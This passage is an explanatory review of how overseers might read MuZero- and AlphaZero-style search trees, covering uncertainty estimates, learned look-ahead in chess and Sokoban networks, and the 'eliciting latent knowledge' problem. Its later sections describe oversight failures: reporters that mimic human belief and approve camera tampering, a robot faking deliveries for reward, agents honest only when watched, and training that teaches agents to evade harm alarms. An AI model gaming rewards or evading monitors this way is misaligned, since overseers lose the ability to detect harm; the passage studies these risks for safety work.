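Here $\sigma_{R,k}$ is the uncertainty of the reward at step *k*, and $\sigma_{k+1}$ is the uncertainty of everything after it. If two rewards on a path have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2, the final value has an uncertainty of 0.5, and the discount is close to 1, the whole path has an uncertainty of about 0.55. The uncertainty of an action's *Q* is the average of σ over all simulations through that action. Because the errors may be correlated, the method does not shrink this uncertainty as visits accumulate, so an unfamiliar part of the tree can be as uncertain after ten thousand visits as it was after ten.

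The starting uncertainties come from a measure of novelty, such as a count of the agent's visits to each state. When there are too many states to count, the method can train a network to copy the outputs of a second, random network on the states the agent has visited. The trained network usually copies poorly on unfamiliar states, so its error indicates how new a state is.

AlphaZero can use the method too. It is given the rules, so its transitions are certain, but its value estimates are still learned from a limited set of games.

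The researchers designed the method for exploration, so they made the search prefer uncertain branches. They tested it on Deep Sea, a grid where the agent has to make the right choice at every row to reach a distant reward. Ordinary AlphaZero almost never solved Deep Sea within the training budget, while the new version did so reliably. The new version also needed far fewer attempts than AlphaZero to write a correct program in a language with only one instruction. These results show that the uncertainty estimates help the agent find new situations, but not how often the true value falls within the stated range, which an overseer would also need to know.

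A display could then show a rejected action as "2 ± 6" instead of "2", so the overseer could see that the agent had little basis for rejecting it. Oren and colleagues also suggest subtracting the uncertainty from the value during search, so that the agent would avoid branches it can't predict.

MuZero's latent states complicate this, because the method must estimate a state's novelty from a vector that may omit much of the world. If the courier robot's model gives a broken vase and an intact one the same latent state, the method will rate them as equally familiar. A low uncertainty would then apply only to the predicted reward, not to whether the vase is broken.

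Uncertainty about the latent state also spreads forward, because each later prediction depends on the steps before it. Oren and colleagues propose treating every prediction after the first unfamiliar step as maximally uncertain. Their MuZero agent solved Deep Sea without this rule, but the rule would suit a cautious overseer. The display could grey out a branch from the first unfamiliar step onward.

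### Checking the model against its own values

An overseer can get a simpler warning from an agent that is already trained. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), Filos, Vértes and colleagues use the fact that an agent with a learned model can estimate the value of one state in several ways. It can use the value estimate directly, or imagine *k* steps, add up the predicted rewards and use the value estimate at the end:

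$$\hat v^{(k)}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}r_i+\gamma^k v(s_k)$$

With a perfect model and perfect values, the estimate would be the same on average for every number of imagined steps *k*, so disagreement shows that the model, the values or both are wrong. If the estimates for 0, 1, 2 and 3 imagined steps are 6, 6.2, 6 and 6.1, their standard deviation is about 0.08. If the estimates are 6, 3.5, 8 and 1, the standard deviation is about 2.6, and the overseer has reason to distrust the node.

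Filos and colleagues tested this on Muesli, an agent with a MuZero-style model, in five video games with automatically generated levels. The estimates agreed well on levels from training and less well on unseen ones. As the agent trained on more levels, the disagreement on unseen levels shrank and its scores on them improved.

The method needs no extra networks, because the agent already predicts rewards and estimates values. The overseer would have to follow the agent's policy when imagining the steps, since a branch chosen by the search can have a different value even when the model and value estimates are accurate. Filos and colleagues left its use inside tree search for later work, but a separate program could calculate the disagreement at each node without changing how the agent acts.

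High disagreement between the value estimate and the outcome of the model's predicted line is much stronger evidence of error than low disagreement is of accuracy. Both can indicate a win when the agent is about to lose. A display should therefore mark high disagreement as a warning, but not show low disagreement as a sign of safety.

### Whether the loss is calibrated when outcomes are random

Chance adds another source of error, which would remain even if the agent had tried every action many times. Voelcker and colleagues ask whether MuZero's loss is "calibrated", meaning that the model and values with the lowest loss are also correct. (In forecasting, the word usually means that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.)

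Whether the loss is calibrated depends more on the model than on the environment. Researchers find that a deterministic model, such as the original MuZero's, has a calibrated loss whether or not the environment is random. They find that the loss is uncalibrated for a stochastic model, which samples its predicted outcomes, even if the environment is deterministic.

Besides making the model's outcomes too similar, the loss can distort the value of each outcome. When the courier robot rings the bell, "home" (10 points) and "out" (nothing) are equally likely, so a perfect stochastic model would sample each half the time. But training compares the sampled outcome with a separately drawn real one, so in half the cases where the model samples "home", the customer was really out. To minimize this part of the loss, the network has to assign both outcomes a value of 5.

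MuZero's loss also includes a term for states encoded directly from observations, which pulls the two values back towards 10 and 0. If the two terms had equal weight, the values would settle at 7.5 and 2.5. The average would still be right, so the robot could make a sound decision about whether to ring the bell. But an overseer looking for the worst outcome would find a value of 2.5 when the true value is 0.

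Voelcker and colleagues propose correcting the model's loss by subtracting the variance, but this does not fix the value of each separate outcome. They recommend using the corrected loss for the model and training the values separately. On 1,000 small random problems, this combination gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. In larger tests with stochastic models, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly helped a simulated humanoid but made less difference for a simulated dog.

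An overseer would mainly benefit from seeing a more trustworthy range of outcomes after each action. With a corrected stochastic model, the display could show "home" and "out" as separate nodes, each with its own value and probability. The overseer could then check those probabilities against how often each outcome occurs when the robot rings the bell. The overseer could not tell from the original MuZero's single node that the robot sometimes gets nothing.

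## Whether the tree explains the action taken

Even if its predictions are wrong, the search tree accurately records how the agent chose its action, because the program computes the action from the tree and the agent's observations affect the action only through it. An overseer who has the visit counts at the root, the temperature and the random draw can repeat the last step and get the same action. If the overseer also has the priors, rewards and values at every node, they can rebuild the visit counts using the selection formula.

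A search tree can record the search accurately and still explain the action poorly. In the three-action example, the agent plays A after 50 simulations because A had a prior of 0.80 and every simulation through A returned 0.55. Both numbers are in the tree, but they came from a neural network, and the tree doesn't show how the network computed them.

Occasionally the tree contains the whole explanation. Suppose AlphaZero finds a checkmate in two moves, and its tree includes every reply the opponent could make, each followed by mate. The score at the end of every line comes from the rules, so a chess player can verify the mate without trusting the network. MuZero's tree doesn't allow this check, because the network supplies the value even where the game is over.

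### How much the search contributes

If an agent would have taken the same action without searching, its search tree adds little to the explanation of that action. MuZero uses search to compute the policy targets it learns from, to choose actions during training (which determines what data it collects), and to choose actions after training. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* measured how much MuZero depends on search by removing it from one of these uses at a time.

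The researchers trained several variants on eight tasks and scaled the scores so that 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is the full MuZero. A variant that looked only one step ahead to compute its targets, and otherwise acted from the policy prior, had a median score of 46.7. The table shows the results of adding full search to training. All three of these variants acted without search when tested.

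| Task | Search for targets only | Search for data only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Go, 9 × 9 | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

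Searching at test time as well raises the median only from 90.3 to 100. In a separate test on the seven tasks other than Go, trained agents scored 7.4 percentage points lower without search than with it. Search at test time made a larger difference in Go and Acrobot. Without it, the Go agent won 40% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, compared with 72% for the full MuZero, and the Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203.

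In most of these tasks, search therefore contributed mostly during training, through trees that the program normally discards. MuZero saves the search policy and root value for each move of its past games, but not the tree that produced them. An overseer who wants to trace the prior back to those searches would have to save the trees during training.

The scores don't show how often the search changed the agent's action. Two actions can earn the same reward, so the search could many times choose a different action from the one the prior favored without affecting the score. It could also prevent a disaster by changing one action in a long episode. An overseer has to check each decision separately to see whether the search changed the action.

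Schrittwieser and colleagues found a similar difference between games when they varied how many simulations trained MuZero agents ran. Across the 57 Atari games, the agents played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the prior. Their scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. In Go, playing strength kept rising with much longer searches, and longer searches continued to help throughout training. The researchers suggest that by the end of training on Atari, the prior had "learned to internalise the benefits of search".

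*Learning through Internalization* (2026) studies networks that first carry out a procedure in many steps and then learn to do it in far fewer. It gives AlphaGo Zero as an example of a program that learned from a computationally intensive search in this way. The paper examines whether the trained network repeats the original steps from layer to layer or finds a shortcut, and reports evidence that may count against repetition. An overseer therefore can't assume that a strong prior contains a small copy of the searches that trained it.

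The long lines of play in a tree may also matter less than they appear to. The planning researchers limited tree depth during training and then tested the agents without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, where deeper trees did better, trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Experiments on Leela Chess Zero suggest that some of the agent's planning happens inside the network. The tree would contain all of the planning if the prior were only a collection of quick rules of thumb, such as a rule that favors moves that attack two pieces at once.

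Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network with the search turned off. Even without search, the network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine what it stores at each one. From 900,000 puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't.

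In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed board, and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board. They then measured how far the odds of the correct move fell. At layer 10, the average effect of patching the square where White's second move would land was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no obvious role would, on average, reduce it only to about 37%.

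They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it in the network, sharply lowered the odds of the correct move in more than 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe also predicted with 92% accuracy where the player's second move would land. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

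Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose difficult positions, so they don't claim the network looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer and branching lines. The network held some information about the player's fourth move, though much less than about the second. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions. Disrupting the square for a later move in one solution often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if it were weighing both. Cruz cannot rule out that this is sophisticated pattern matching rather than planning.

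The network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. In 45.6% of these puzzles, the solution ends in checkmate. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working much as usual.

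The late layers seemed to replace risky moves with safe ones. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

In these puzzles, the correct move had a median prior of only 16%. An overseer who saw a prior that low in a search tree might conclude that the network had largely missed the move, even though an earlier layer had ranked it first.

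### Plans in agents without a search tree

A Sokoban agent provides further evidence that a network can learn to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It has no search tree and no separate model of the game. It pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and its network runs three rounds of computation before each move.

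The researchers would call this planning only if they had evidence that the agent formed plans, evaluated their consequences, and acted on them. They first trained small probes to predict from the activations for each square whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the picture of the board. Together, the predicted pushes usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

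They then watched the paths develop. In one example, the agent began with a short route, found it blocked and replaced it with a longer one. Several paths grew at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The researchers also edited the activations that represented a plan, and could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different one.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network of this type. Certain channels store future moves, and the weights between them encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can replace it.

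The third kind of evidence matters because a probe can read something that the network doesn't use, as with the vase in the courier robot's latent state. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models and finds that strong representations of future output don't always shape that output.

MuZero may combine both forms of planning. For Sokoban, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* built MuZero's dynamics network from the same family of networks that Bush and colleagues studied. A single step in that agent's tree could therefore involve some planning within the network. This is only a reason to investigate, because MuZero's version ran one round of computation per step instead of three, and neither Sokoban study tested whether such planning occurs.

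### What the tree leaves out

Suppose the main line in a chess tree ends five moves ahead, and the network looks three moves further from the last node. The agent's decision then depends on moves up to eight ahead, but the last three affect the tree only through the numbers at that node. The experiments on Leela tested only the move probabilities. The value estimate may also depend on look-ahead, because the two outputs share most of the network.

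When an action has no visits, the search has not tried it, but the network may still have computed where it leads and given it a low prior for that reason. The network may instead have given the low prior from a learned pattern, without looking ahead. The tree looks the same in both cases, so an overseer cannot tell from it which happened.

The amount of planning hidden inside the network probably varies. The evidence comes from one chess network and a few Sokoban agents, and other networks may rely more on simple patterns. Longer searches make more of the comparison between moves visible in the tree, because the prior has less influence on the visit counts as simulations accumulate. But the network still supplies the value of each new node unless the rules determine it.

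### Tests on a single decision

An overseer can find out how much the tree contributed to one particular action. The cheapest test compares the policy prior *P* with the search policy π, using a measure such as

$$D=\frac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a)-P(a)\big|$$

*D* is 0 if the search changed nothing and 1 if it moved all the probability to actions that had none before. In the three-action example, *D* is 0.08 after 50 simulations and 0.69 after 800. The overseer should use the prior from before the program adds any noise.

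A large *D* shows that the search changed the agent's preferences, so the tree is where to look for the reason. On the puzzles that Leela's network got wrong, the search used in training gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average, despite its low prior. A small *D* may mean that the search examined the alternatives and found them worse, or that it was too short to examine them, as it was after 50 simulations in the example.

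A second test is to run the search again with fewer simulations. Sandmann and colleagues did this on the same 8,648 puzzles with Leela's full engine:

| Search budget, in nodes | Puzzles where the engine plays the correct first move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

With one node, the engine plays the move with the highest prior, so it gets all of these puzzles wrong. Eight nodes are enough to solve more than half. One reason is that the network's value estimate is already better than its prior. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

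For a single decision, the overseer looks for the simulation budget at which the action changes. If the agent would take the same action with 1, 8, 32 and 800 simulations, the prior was enough to produce it. If the action changes between 32 and 128, something in simulations 33 to 128 changed it. In AlphaZero's and MuZero's ordinary search, the first 32 simulations are the same whether the total is 32 or 800, provided the root noise is the same. An overseer who has saved the order of the simulations can therefore find where the action changes without rerunning the search. Gumbel MuZero divides its visits according to the total budget, so the overseer has to rerun its search at each budget.

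The third test changes a value and checks whether the action changes. In the three-action example with 800 simulations, C returns 0.70 and the agent plays it. If the overseer lowers C's returns and repeats the search, the agent keeps playing C until they fall to about 0.62. At 0.60 it plays A, although A returns only 0.55. The gap between 0.55 and 0.62 measures the advantage A still gets from its larger prior.

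Changing a single node requires more care, because early values affect where later simulations go. Suppose the budget is 600 simulations, and the overseer changes only the first value found beyond C, from 0.70 to 0. Correcting the average in the saved tree would lower C's mean only from 0.700 to 0.698, because C has about 420 visits by the end of the search. C would still have the most visits.

Repeating the search gives a different answer. After the bad first result, the search doesn't return to C until about the 378th simulation. C then gets all the remaining visits, but by the 600th simulation it has only about 224, compared with 343 for A, so the agent plays A. With 800 simulations, C overtakes A and the agent plays C again. Whether the node decides the action therefore depends on the simulation budget, so the overseer has to run the test with the budget the agent used.

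The overseer can edit the prior in the same way. If all three actions in the example had equal priors, the search would try C within seven simulations and choose it after 50. The original choice of A after 50 simulations therefore depended on the prior. With MuZero, the search might also choose a new action only because the learned model, which is less accurate on unlikely actions, overestimates its value.

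All three tests identify the stored numbers that the action depended on, but they don't explain why the network produced those numbers. On the chess puzzles, they would show that the prior favoured a quiet move and that a few more simulations changed the choice because of the high values after the sacrifice. They would not show that an earlier layer had already favoured the sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues had to examine the network's activations to discover that.

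### Comparison with written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than a table of visit counts, but the answer need not depend on it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives two examples in which a language model plays the best available move on a three-by-three noughts and crosses board despite errors in its written reasoning. In the first, the model writes that the board has two Os and one empty square, when it has one O and six empty squares. In the second, the model writes out a plan to force a win, but it misdescribes the pieces on the board and has the opponent blocking on a square that is already occupied.

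The model could hardly have found the right moves from those descriptions, so something else in the network must have contributed. The paper therefore uses measurements inside the network, rather than the written reasoning, to determine how the model chooses its moves.

An overseer can test written reasoning much as they would test a node's value, by altering a sentence and checking whether the answer changes. The answer may or may not change. But if the agent plays the most visited action at the root, the overseer already knows that giving another action the most visits will make the agent play it.

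## Whether the tree can reveal unwanted aims or side effects

Planning agents seem to give an overseer a way to detect harmful plans early. Before carrying out such a plan, an agent has to simulate it and rate it above the alternatives, and both steps leave a record. An overseer who reads that record could stop the agent before it acts.

An overseer can use the search tree to stop a harmful plan only if the plan appears in the tree and the overseer recognises it as harmful. The value estimates must also show why the agent favours the plan, and the overseer must have enough time to step in.

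### The case for reading plans

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, describes the kind of agent that best suits this hope. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), he expects artificial general intelligence to combine a learned world model, a learned value function and a planner, and sees this as a natural extension of systems like MuZero. The value function's inputs are the world model's latent variables, so the agent can only like, dislike or plan to bring about things that its world model represents. Similarly, a person has to know what football is to like it or plan a game of it.

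If Byrnes is right, whatever such an agent aims for corresponds to something in its world model, where an overseer might find it. But this doesn't apply to side effects, because a robot can break a vase without having any concept of vases.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The AI searches over sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. The search could be brute force or, according to a footnote, Monte Carlo tree search with learned heuristics.

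Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but their videos would still look fine. If people could ask the prediction model whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer, they could reject those sequences without understanding how the tampering worked.

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) has a more modest aim, which is to predict what an agent will do so that people can interrupt it as a last resort. For example, they could stop a self-driving car that is about to run a red light to save time.

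### Whether the plan appears in the tree

Chung and colleagues tested how much a MuZero agent's search tree helps predict its next moves. They trained the agent on Sokoban, then trained a separate network to predict its next five actions. This network got all five right 40% of the time when it received only the current screen and action, and 87% of the time when it also received the most visited line in the search tree. If mistakes on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Adding the second and third most visited lines did not improve the predictions.

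The researchers also tested two agents without a search tree, including one of the type that Bush and colleagues studied. Giving the predictor these agents' internal activations improved its forecasts only moderately. An explicit plan is therefore much more useful for predicting an agent's next few moves than the activations of a network that plans internally or not at all.

Five moves is a short horizon, though. A search of 50 simulations can't reach a harm that lies 200 moves away, so the harm can affect the tree only through the value estimates.

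The tree will also contain many harmful lines that the agent never follows. In almost every game, a chess program looks at lines where it loses its queen. The overseer has to concentrate on the lines that the agent is likely to play, which is why the most visited line was so useful to the predictor.

### Whether the overseer can recognise the harm

Harm is harder to recognise in MuZero's latent states than in AlphaZero's real positions, and a second experiment by Chung and colleagues shows how. They painted one random empty square blue in each Sokoban level and trained a predictor of whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The paint made no difference to the game, and stepping on the square resembles a side effect because it neither gains nor loses the agent any reward.

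Internal activations did not help with this prediction for the two agents without a search tree. Chung and colleagues think these agents may ignore the tile because it doesn't affect the reward. For the agent that does no planning, predictions improved slightly when the predictor received activations from every block of layers instead of only the last, perhaps because the earlier layers still contained information about the tile.

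MuZero's plans did help, but the researchers had modified the agent. They gave it a world model that predicts the screen, and trained it with an added loss for errors in those predictions so that the model would cover features unrelated to reward. The predictor also saw the current screen, so it could have combined the planned moves with the tile's present position. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary MuZero's latent states would record the tile.

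When the researchers used a much smaller world model, the tile was missing from its predicted screens. In the same example, the model predicted that the agent could push a box through a wall.

### Three kinds of harm

Whether the value estimates help reveal a harm depends on how that harm affects the agent's reward. Suppose the courier robot from the earlier examples earns 10 points when its app records a delivery and loses 4 if it damages a parked car.

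| Harm | Effect on reward | What the tree shows |
|---|---|---|
| The robot scrapes a parked car | costs 4 points | a predicted reward of −4 at that step, if the model is accurate |
| The robot marks a parcel as delivered but keeps it | earns 10 points | the same high value as a real delivery |
| The robot breaks a vase | none | possibly nothing |

Harms that reduce reward are the easiest to find, because the agent has to predict them to plan well. The agent may still choose a plan that includes them. If a shortcut past the car is worth 15 points before the 4-point penalty and the safe route is worth 10, the shortcut has a value of 11 and the robot takes it. An overseer who compared only the two values would see nothing wrong. The −4 appears in the predicted reward for one step, or only as part of a value estimate if the search stops before that step. The overseer also can't tell from the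 −4 alone what happened, since a road toll could carry the same penalty.

Harmful plans that earn reward have high values, just as good plans do. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes argues that there is no principled distinction between a clever way to meet a specification and a loophole in it. Designers who build an agent to find unexpected solutions will get both. An alarm for lines with surprisingly high values would flag the false delivery, but it would also flag the queen sacrifice that a grandmaster learned from AlphaZero.

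The agent's reward history may not show what it is aiming for, either. As Byrnes points out, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying can fit the same history. Agents trained on either penalty could give honest plans high values whenever people can check, and their values would differ only when nobody can.

MuZero may not even represent the dishonest part of such a plan. To predict the 10 points, the courier's model has to track whether the app will record a delivery, but not where the parcel is, unless that affects a later reward. The agent could learn to make false deliveries regularly without a latent variable for "the customer has no parcel". Byrnes's football argument is therefore less reassuring here than it seems, because the agent can aim for the reward without representing what makes the plan wrong.

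Harms that leave reward unchanged, like the broken vase, can be missing from the latent state. If the latent state is the same whether the vase is broken or intact, every decoder must give the same answer in both cases. If the vase is broken in 30% of the situations that share this latent state, the best a decoder can do is report a 30% chance of breakage every time. A larger decoder or more training examples would not help distinguish the two cases.

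### Translators that report what people expect to see

Even when a latent state contains the relevant fact, an overseer needs a way to translate it into human terms. Christiano and colleagues use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting truthful reports of the information a model already contains.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers adding a "reporter" to the SmartVault that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those examples. A "direct translator" finds what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and gives that as its answer.

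The two disagree only when the video would fool people, and people can't label those cases correctly. If they mislabel a few training examples, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes. An overseer who relied on it would approve the plans that tamper with the camera most convincingly.

A decoder trained to reconstruct MuZero's observations has a similar limitation by design. If the courier's plan ends with the camera facing a photograph of an intact vase, an accurate decoder will draw an intact vase.

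Christiano and colleagues try many ways of favouring the direct translator, and look for a case where each one fails. For example, one person could secretly tamper with the SmartVault and label the result truthfully, so that a reporter imitating an ordinary observer would give the wrong answer. But a reporter could pass this test by imitating a much more careful observer, and it would still miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands.

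Another idea is to penalize reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor should usually compute that the diamond is gone before it computes what the camera will show, so a direct translator could answer from an earlier stage. A competent robber can reverse this order by tampering with the camera first and stealing the diamond only if nobody could notice. The predictor can then compute that people will see a diamond before it computes whether the diamond is still there.

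Penalizing the reporter's computing time looks more promising to Christiano and colleagues, because a direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, whereas a human simulator has to reason from the video from scratch. They couldn't rule out that a well-chosen set of difficult training examples would make this work.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reject reporters whose activations help another model predict what people will believe. This test is hard to apply cleanly because an honest reporter's answers also predict people's beliefs whenever people are not fooled.

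These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but they don't show how often it would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible failure, because they want a method that still works for AI far more capable than people. For straightforward cases, they think a combination of imperfect methods might work in practice.

The problem also assumes that the model contains the relevant information. The SmartVault's predictor has to account for tampering to predict the video correctly, so that information is somewhere in its calculations. MuZero may be able to make all its predictions without the missing fact, in which case even an honest reporter could not report it.

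### Whether there is time to act

*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* warns against relying on interpretability alone. Some entries in a world model may be impossible to understand, like the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charming. If each entry takes careful study, nobody can examine millions of them. Byrnes also expects future agents to keep learning while they work, so overseers would have to keep pausing them to examine what had changed. A company that did this might lose to a less careful competitor.

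Continual learning is a particular problem for decoders because it changes the networks that produce the latent states. A decoder fitted to last month's states may decode this month's incorrectly. An overseer can avoid this by freezing the agent's networks before deployment, but the agent then can't learn from its work.

An automatic alarm would be faster than a person, but Chung and colleagues warn that a false alarm could lead people to shut down an agent that was doing nothing wrong. False alarms are a bigger problem when harms are rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's next 10,000 decisions would cause harm, and an alarm catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It goes off about 109 times, and only 8% of those alarms are real. An overseer who stopped the agent at every alarm would interrupt it about twelve times for each harm prevented, which may be acceptable for a surgical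 robot but not for a delivery service.

Reading a plan too early would cause some false alarms. Bush and colleagues suspect that mistakes in the plans they decoded from their Sokoban agent are best seen as intermediate steps in its planning. Similarly, the leading line in a search tree after 20 simulations may no longer lead after 50. Waiting until the search ends avoids these false alarms but leaves less time to respond.

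### Predicting what the overseer cares about

The most direct remedy for a harm that the latent state omits is to train the model to predict it. In the courier's case, designers could add an output for the probability that the vase is broken:

$$L=L_{\text{MuZero}}+\lambda\sum_{k=0}^{K}L_{\text{harm}}(h_k,y_k)$$

$h_k$ is the predicted probability that the vase is broken after *k* imagined steps, $y_k$ is 1 if the vase was actually broken at that point and 0 if not, and λ sets the weight of the new term. A latent state that is the same for broken and intact vases now increases the loss, so training pushes the network to distinguish them. The overseer can also read $h_k$ at every node.

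Someone has to think of the harm beforehand and label examples of it. If the labels come from people watching the robot's camera, the output learns to predict what those people would say, which makes it a human simulator. Labels from an inspector who visits the hall would be better but cost more.

Rare harms also give the network a weak training signal. If the vase is broken in half of the training examples, a network that always predicts 50% has an average loss of about 0.69 (using cross-entropy, the usual measure for such predictions). If it is broken in one example in 10,000, a network that always predicts that rate has an average loss of only about 0.001, so learning to predict which vases break can reduce the loss by at most that much. Designers can add examples of broken vases, but to collect them the robot has to break some vases or practise in a simulator.

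Training a model to reconstruct the agent's observations avoids having to name each harm. Chung and colleagues did not tell the world model which event they would later predict, and found that the extra loss on the predicted screen did not hurt the agent's play. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* found that a reconstruction loss made MuZero's model slightly more accurate. Small details can still disappear, as the blue tile did in the smaller model, and predicting a whole camera image of a real street is much harder than predicting a Sokoban screen.

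If a trusted simulator exists, replaying the planned actions in it avoids the latent states. Chung and colleagues tried a related method on the two agents that have no search tree. They trained a separate world model to predict the screen, let the agent act inside it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor.

With an accurate world model, forecasts based on simulating the agent were better than those based on MuZero's plans. The researchers then made the world model less reliable in three ways: by shrinking it, by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, and by showing the agent's position inaccurately. Simulation-based forecasts of actions generally worsened more than those based on explicit plans. An agent in a faulty simulation may see situations unlike any from its training and behave differently, whereas an agent tends to follow its plan even if it made the plan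 with a faulty model. For the blue tile, neither method was consistently better.

Overseers can also use several reporters. Christiano and colleagues propose training a varied group and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. They reason that if a reporter contradicts what a person would say, there is probably a reason. This increases false alarms. If ten reporters each raised a false alarm 1% of the time, independently, at least one would do so in about 9.6% of cases.

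### Training an agent against the overseer's readings

Once designers can measure harm, they may be tempted to train the agent to keep the measurement low. A loss that penalizes high readings can remove information about the vase from the latent state, whereas a loss that penalizes wrong predictions of harm keeps that information there.

Suppose designers add the alarm's reading to MuZero's loss and let training adjust the representation and dynamics networks. Training can lower the reading by changing the robot's behaviour, or by changing the latent state so that the alarm no longer detects the broken vase. Because the vase doesn't affect the reward, nothing else in the loss opposes the second change. If the vase did affect the reward, the network would have to keep the information that it was broken, but might encode it in a way that the alarm can't read. A newly trained decoder might recover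 that information, but it couldn't recover information the network had dropped.

Subtracting the reading from the reward instead, with the alarm held fixed, creates a different problem. Suppose the hall route earns 10 points, a slower route across the porch earns 8, and the robot loses 5 times the alarm's reading. With a correct reading of 1, the hall is worth only 5, so the robot chooses the porch. But if the alarm was never trained on trips where the robot goes through the hall backwards, it might read 0.1 for one. That plan would then be worth 9.5, and the search would favour it even though the vase still breaks. A search that tries many plans is good at finding the few where the alarm is wrong, much as the adversary found positions that KataGo misjudged.

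Designers can cause the same problem without using the alarm in training. If they train 20 agents and deploy the one that sets off the alarm least often, they may pick the safest agent or the one whose latent states the alarm classifies least accurately.

Chung and colleagues did not measure this effect. They fitted their predictors after they had finished training each agent, so the agents could not adapt to the predictors. Bush and colleagues edited their agent's plans but did not train it to avoid detection, and their agent had no search tree.

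Christiano and colleagues say their argument for using many reporters fails once designers optimize any of them to give alarming answers. They would also train some reporters on data withheld from the predictor, so that it can't reliably infer what the evaluators can detect. For MuZero, designers could similarly keep one alarm out of training and use it only to stop the agent. But if they retrain the agent after each stop until that alarm no longer goes off, they still gradually select for agents that don't trigger it.
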